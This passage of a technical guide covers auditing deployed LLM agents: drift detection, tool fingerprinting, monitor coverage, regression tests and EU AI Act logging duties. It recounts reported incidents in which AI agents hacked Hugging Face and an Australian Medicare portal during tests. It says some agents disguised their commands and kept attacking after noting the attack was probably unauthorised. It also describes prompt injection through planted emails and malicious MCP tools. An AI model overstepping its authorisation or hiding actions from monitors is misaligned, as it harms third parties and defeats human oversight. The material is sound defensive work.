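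Wu also asked whether the checks in place before each of 15 incidents could have caught it. None could have caught its incident fully, and two would have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would block at least half of a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases. The study left out any incident that the earlier checks had stopped, so the absence of full catches is weaker evidence against them than it looks. The 70% may be high because this operator set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, also classified the incidents, and nobody independent reviewed their classifications.

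So the percentages don't transfer to other systems, but the weekly reading takes little enough effort that other teams can copy it. Reading a few dozen of the invoice agent's conversations should turn up a failure that affects many customers, such as promised invoices that never arrive, but it probably won't turn up a rare leak.

### Detection delay in two incidents

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how long detection can take. Both involved internal agents running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's products during training or evaluation.

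In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report, and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Response |
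|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handle the July incident do not learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious network activity | On-call staff trace it to the test and decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal server that agents have compromised | OpenAI repairs the server and resumes testing on 7 July |
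| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and discloses it on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | The two companies compare records and find that they are investigating the same incident |

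Hugging Face, which uses language models to sort its security alerts, was the first to notice the intrusion, from a combination of several signals. Its records did not show whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified the agents nine days after the compromise began. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected.

Missing alerts only partly explain the delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several warnings and did not act on them. The tool that raised the alert on 27 June worked, and a test that measured only the time to an alert would have recorded a success. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity by default unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

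OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI claims that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already used the investigation's findings to improve recall for this kind of behaviour, so success on this case is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate.

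METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The outside investigators, who worked at Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of those took part in the attack. Their data lacked a small part of the activity, and there was so much text that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

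In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some of the commands they ran. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with the first finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts. Either way, a team should not rely on the agent's transcript alone. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack, so that part of the timeline comes only from the companies' own accounts.

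The second incident went undetected for much longer. On 18 June, US time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 55 days later. The team found the run in a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs.

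OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, about four weeks later. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat unread for more than 35 hours. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says an investigation will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

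OpenAI evidently had enough of a record for its review to find the Medicare run, but that record did not lead to an alert at the time. The invoice team could have the same delay if it stores complete traces but examines them only after a complaint.

Both incidents occurred in one company's research systems, and undiscovered incidents have no measured delay, so neither figure is an estimate of the usual delay.

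### Limits that remain after testing

A monitor can miss an action because the monitor never receives a record of it. OpenAI's reasoning monitors, for example, could not flag anything in tests where they were not running. Testing each path finds such gaps only on the paths the team has listed. The team can fix a gap by adding a sensor or closing the path, but not by replacing the existing monitor's model with a better one.

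Even with a complete record, the purpose of an action may be unclear. A message that sends bills to an accountant looks the same whether the customer hired him or a fraudster invented him. The agent's written reasoning sometimes helps. For example, some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on. But written reasoning is becoming less reliable, and when it doesn't reveal the purpose, the invoice team has to ask the customer.

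Harm can also build up over many steps that each look harmless. Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. An invoice agent might reveal one line of a customer's bill in each of 30 sessions. A monitor that keeps a separate state for each session would miss this pattern. Catching it would also require daily totals, such as the number of sessions with questions about the same customer. The team can test these totals by splitting a seeded leak across several sessions.

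A monitor may raise a correct alert only after the damage is done. If it flags 45 of 50 seeded leaks, but only 30 of them before the email is sent, its recall is 90% but it can prevent only 60% of the leaks. The team should report both numbers. For reversible actions, such as editing a template, recall may be good enough.

Finally, some events are too rare or too strange to be in any test set. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, a test on 10,000 ordinary runs has about a 90% chance of containing no example. The team can seed only the rare failures it has thought of, and most of the incidents in Wu's retrospective were unanticipated. Fixed test sets also overstate how well a monitor performs against adversaries who adapt to it. For these cases, the invoice team has to rely on limits that work without detection, such as a database account that can read only the logged-in customer's bills.

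## Keeping the audit current after release

A restricted database account that passed every test at release can stop protecting customers if an engineer widens its access to fix an urgent fault, even if the agent's code stays the same. An audit is continuous if each such change triggers the checks whose results it could alter and the team keeps those results.

Without those checks, old results can stop applying. Hou and colleagues, for example, assume that an agent's code, framework configuration and tool definitions do not change after deployment. If a tool does change, a clean report from their loop scanner no longer covers the running agent.

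| Change | Checks to repeat | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code or a library | Scan with written rules, tests for past flaws, sandbox test of new findings | Commit, versions of scanner and rules, reason for closing each finding |
| Model version | Seeded violations, harmless tasks run live, alert thresholds | Exact version, recall and false alarms before and after |
| Standing instructions | Live tasks with and without planted emails | Old and new text, results for both |
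| Tool description or arguments | Search for hidden instructions, monitor rules for that tool, direct calls with forbidden values | Old and new definition, name of the approver |
| Permission or MCP setting | Marker-file test, test with two customers, coverage checklist | Old and new setting, reason, expiry date of any exception |
| MCP server | Tool list, sandbox run, network destinations | Server version, fingerprint of its package, results |
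| Monitor rule, threshold or log format | Known harmful and harmless traces | Version, verdict on each trace |
| No change for a month | Scan with updated rules, search for newly published vulnerabilities in libraries | Date, versions, findings |

Fast checks can run on every change. Zhang, Nian and Zhao report that Agent Audit scans about 22,000 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds. It can also fail a build if a finding reaches a chosen severity. Live tests with a model cost more, so the team can save them for changes to the model, the instructions, the tools or their permissions.

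Agent Audit can also limit its report to findings absent from an earlier baseline scan. This saves developers from rereading old warnings, but a change elsewhere can make an old warning important. Suppose the team accepted a warning about the helper `run_cmd` because every caller passed a fixed command. Someone then adds a tool that passes text from an email to `run_cmd`. Agent Audit doesn't follow data between functions, so it may report nothing new. The team should store its reason with each accepted finding and reopen the finding when the reason no longer holds.

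### Drift from the approved configuration

Configuration drift is a difference between the configuration that the team approved and the one that is running. To detect it, the team saves the approved model version, standing instructions, permissions and tool definitions. The harness puts each item into a standard form, for instance by sorting its fields, and computes a fingerprint. It repeats this at the start of every session and whenever a server announces a change to its tools. If a tool's fingerprint differs, the harness withholds that tool until somebody approves the new definition. An entry for the invoice agent's mail tool might look like this:

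```json
{
  "tool": "send_message",
  "server": "mail-tools 2.3.1",
  "definition_hash": "a41f09...",
  "permission": "ask unless recipient is on file",
  "last_audit": "2026-10-01",
  "tests": ["seeded leaks", "wrong customer"]
}
```

A tool server can change while the agent's code stays the same, because the agent's repository may contain only the server's address or the command that starts it. When the harness connects, it requests the list of tools and puts their names, descriptions and arguments into the prompt. If the server's operator installs a new version, the agent uses it in the next session, and a scan of the agent's repository finds no difference.

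Even a well-meant change can create a gap. Suppose the operator adds an optional `bcc` argument. The monitor's rule compares only the `to` address with the address on file, so a planted email could lead the agent to send the customer her bills with a hidden copy to an attacker. The fingerprint would reveal the new argument, and the team could extend the rule to every recipient field before approving the change.

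The fingerprint would not change if the operator altered only the program behind the definition. For a local server, the team can pin the package to one version and fingerprint it. For a remote server, the team has to test behaviour, for instance by sending a test message each day and checking what the mail server delivers. A hostile server could still recognise the test messages and treat them differently.

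Agent Audit has a rule for detecting drift from a saved baseline. Its `inspect` command connects to a running MCP server and examines the tool descriptions without executing any tools. It checks for instructions that override the agent's own, addresses to which data could leak, and text meant to influence other tools. It also compares tool names across servers, because a malicious tool may imitate the name of a trusted one. Zhang, Nian and Zhao describe this command only for connections through a local process's standard input and output, so a team with remote servers may need another way to inspect them. Their benchmark has only three samples of MCP supply-chain attacks, and only one of these concerns drift, which is too few to show how reliably the scanner detects drift.

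The model can also change if the team requests it by a general name that the provider later assigns to a newer version. The team should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and compare it with the version that the trace shows produced the response.

### From a parts list to an audit record

Many software companies keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* proposes a version for agents that also lists model weights, system prompts, initial memory and MCP servers. It includes the date of each server's last security review, but only as an optional field, and a date doesn't identify what the reviewer examined. The inventory of agent skills in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) is more useful here because it records a fingerprint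 of each skill's content, along with its permissions, dependencies and known vulnerabilities.

An inventory can miss components that the software downloads later. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) reports 98.7% fidelity in reproducing data-analysis workflows. The deviations came from operating-system libraries that were missing from the original inventory because the workflows fetched them at run time. An agent that installs packages during a task would create the same problem, although these workflows were not agents.

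*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the inventory to the record of each run. Its Agent-BOM is a graph with two layers. One contains lasting parts, such as code, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and the other contains what happened in a run, including the input, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. Edges connect the layers, for example by linking an action to the tool it called. Labels on the nodes and edges record facts such as where a text came from and whether a user confirmed an action.

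An audit rule for this graph has four parts:

*R* = ⟨*v*ₑₙₜᵣᵧ, *P*_back, *P*_fwd, *C*⟩

The audit starts at a suspicious node or edge in the graph, traces back to the cause and forward to the effects, and then checks whether the conditions for a violation hold. In one test, an attacker gave the agent a command to delete its workspace, disguised as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it in long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and ran the command. The graph connects the deletion to the session in which the attacker planted the rule, whereas a log of the later session alone would not.

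Li, Zhang and colleagues reproduced four attack scenarios on OpenClaw and report that Agent-BOM reconstructed all of them. They report no tests on harmless runs and no error rates, so the study shows that the graph can represent these attacks but not how reliably its rules would detect other attacks. The method also needs recording points inside the harness, because the graph has gaps if the harness doesn't record how it builds the prompt or reads memory. The researchers assume that an attacker can't tamper with the records.

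### Exchanging findings between the scanner and the monitor

Runtime records could help with the many false alarms from static rules such as ClawAudit's. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose recording prompts, tool arguments, memory writes, permission decisions, network destinations and file access during representative runs. A finding would rank higher if untrusted data reached the flagged operation in one of those runs, such as model output reaching a shell. A path-traversal warning would rank lower if no outside data ever influenced the path.

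They have not built or tested this ranking, so its effect on precision is unknown. Other work gives only indirect support. AgentLens confirmed vulnerabilities by running agents, but it used tasks written for the tests instead of production records. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) describes a system that uses runtime evidence to judge whether a vulnerability is exploitable in a particular environment. That system works with inventories of software components rather than a scanner's findings in an agent's own code.

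A path that never appears in the runtime records may still be unsafe. The invoice agent might use one tool only at the end of the year, and an attacker will try inputs that ordinary customers never send. The records may also be incomplete, since a trace of tool calls doesn't show whether an address that reached `fetch_page` also reached the shell inside it. Reviewers can therefore use runtime records to decide which findings to review first, but the records don't justify closing the rest.

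The team can also use a static finding to decide what the monitor should watch. If a scan finds command injection in `fetch_page` on Friday and the fix can't go out until Monday, the harness can switch the tool off or hold each call for approval. A kernel monitor can stop any unexpected program the tool starts, but if the monitor can't observe the flawed operation, switching the tool off is safer. The team should attach any temporary rule to the finding and remove the rule only after the fix is running in production and has passed its test.

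### From one alert to a regression test

Suppose the monitor holds the message that would send three bills to the stranger, and a reviewer rejects it. The team checks the mail server's deliveries to confirm that no bills left the company, removes the planted email, and searches earlier traces for its sender. The team then asks why the agent could email the stranger.

The mail tool had accepted any address from the model. The developers replace it, for bills, with a tool that accepts only a contact from the logged-in customer's file:

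```python
@tool
def send_bills(contact_id, bill_ids):
    address = contacts.lookup(session.customer, contact_id)
    files = bills.load(session.customer, bill_ids)
    mail.send(address, files)
```

A customer who wants to add her accountant has to confirm the new contact on a separate page. This is less convenient than asking in the chat, but a planted email can no longer supply the address.

The team also writes a scanner rule so that nobody reintroduces the flaw. The rule treats tool parameters as sources, the address argument of `mail.send` as a sink, and `contacts.lookup` as a sanitizer. It should flag the old code but not the new code. When the team runs it on the whole repository, it might find a `send_reminder` tool that still accepts any address.

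ClawAudit's results on OpenClaw indicate that rules based on past flaws can find later ones, but such rules can also be too narrow. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that recall for command injection fell on the later advisories because two CodeQL queries matched a narrower form of shell command than those advisories contained. The invoice team should therefore test its rule on variants, such as an address in `bcc` or one that passes through a helper function. The researchers also suggest having a language model draft rules from an advisory, the vulnerable code and its fix, with people reviewing the drafts, but they haven't tested this.

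The regression test has four parts:

1. Call `send_bills` directly with a contact from another customer's file. The call must fail.
2. Run the whole agent with the planted mail 20 times, because the model's output varies. If it would attempt the leak in 10% of runs, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of including at least one attempt (1 − 0.9²⁰). No bills may leave in any run.
3. Replay the original trace through the monitor, which must still hold the message. Otherwise, the code fix could hide a broken monitor.
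4. Send bills to an accountant whom the customer has confirmed. This must still work.

The team should store the alert, fix, rule and tests under one incident number. Each ClawAudit rule likewise cites an advisory it is based on, so a later reviewer can find out why the rule exists. The test trace should contain invented names and bills, so the team can keep it after deleting the customer's data.

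### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU AI Act's logging and monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 19, providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, who use the system. Article 72 requires providers to monitor the system after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents.

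The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the dates in July 2026:

| Duty | Applies from | Does it cover the invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Record events and keep logs | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I | Probably not |
| Monitor after release and report serious incidents | Unclear for some products, as explained below | Probably not |
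| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Yes, if it serves customers in the EU |
| Mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August | Probably, if it serves customers in the EU |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses in Annex III. An agent that answers questions about bills does not obviously fall under any of them. That could change if the company let the agent assess whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The company would then have to check whether it can still delete message contents after 30 days, given the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

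The start date for monitoring is less clear. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of certain high-risk products under Annex I. This is hard to reconcile with the Omnibus, which postpones until 2028 the rules that classify those products as high-risk. Their providers should therefore take legal advice. The Omnibus also drops the planned compulsory monitoring template. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

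A change log can also serve as legal evidence. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus's recitals don't specify whether a new model version is such a change, so a team should record what it changed and why it considered the change minor or significant.

The invoice agent must identify itself as AI. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that this duty applies to chatbots of every risk class, unless it is obvious from context that the user is dealing with AI. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the duty covers organisations with chatbots under their own brand. The team should therefore test that the notice still appears after each change to the chat window. If bills leak, data-protection law matters more. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation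 normally requires a company to report a personal-data breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it. A complete trace makes it easier to establish whose data leaked.

Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary for private companies in the United States. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends monitoring AI systems in production and planning for incident response, recovery and change management. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* describes both this framework and the EU AI Act as increasingly requiring transparency about third-party components, but the framework creates no legal duty. It also contains no specific checks for tool calls or MCP servers. In August 2025 NIST proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, including some for single and multiple agents, and in January 2026 it asked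 for public comments on agent security. Neither step required companies like the invoice agent's to monitor their agents.
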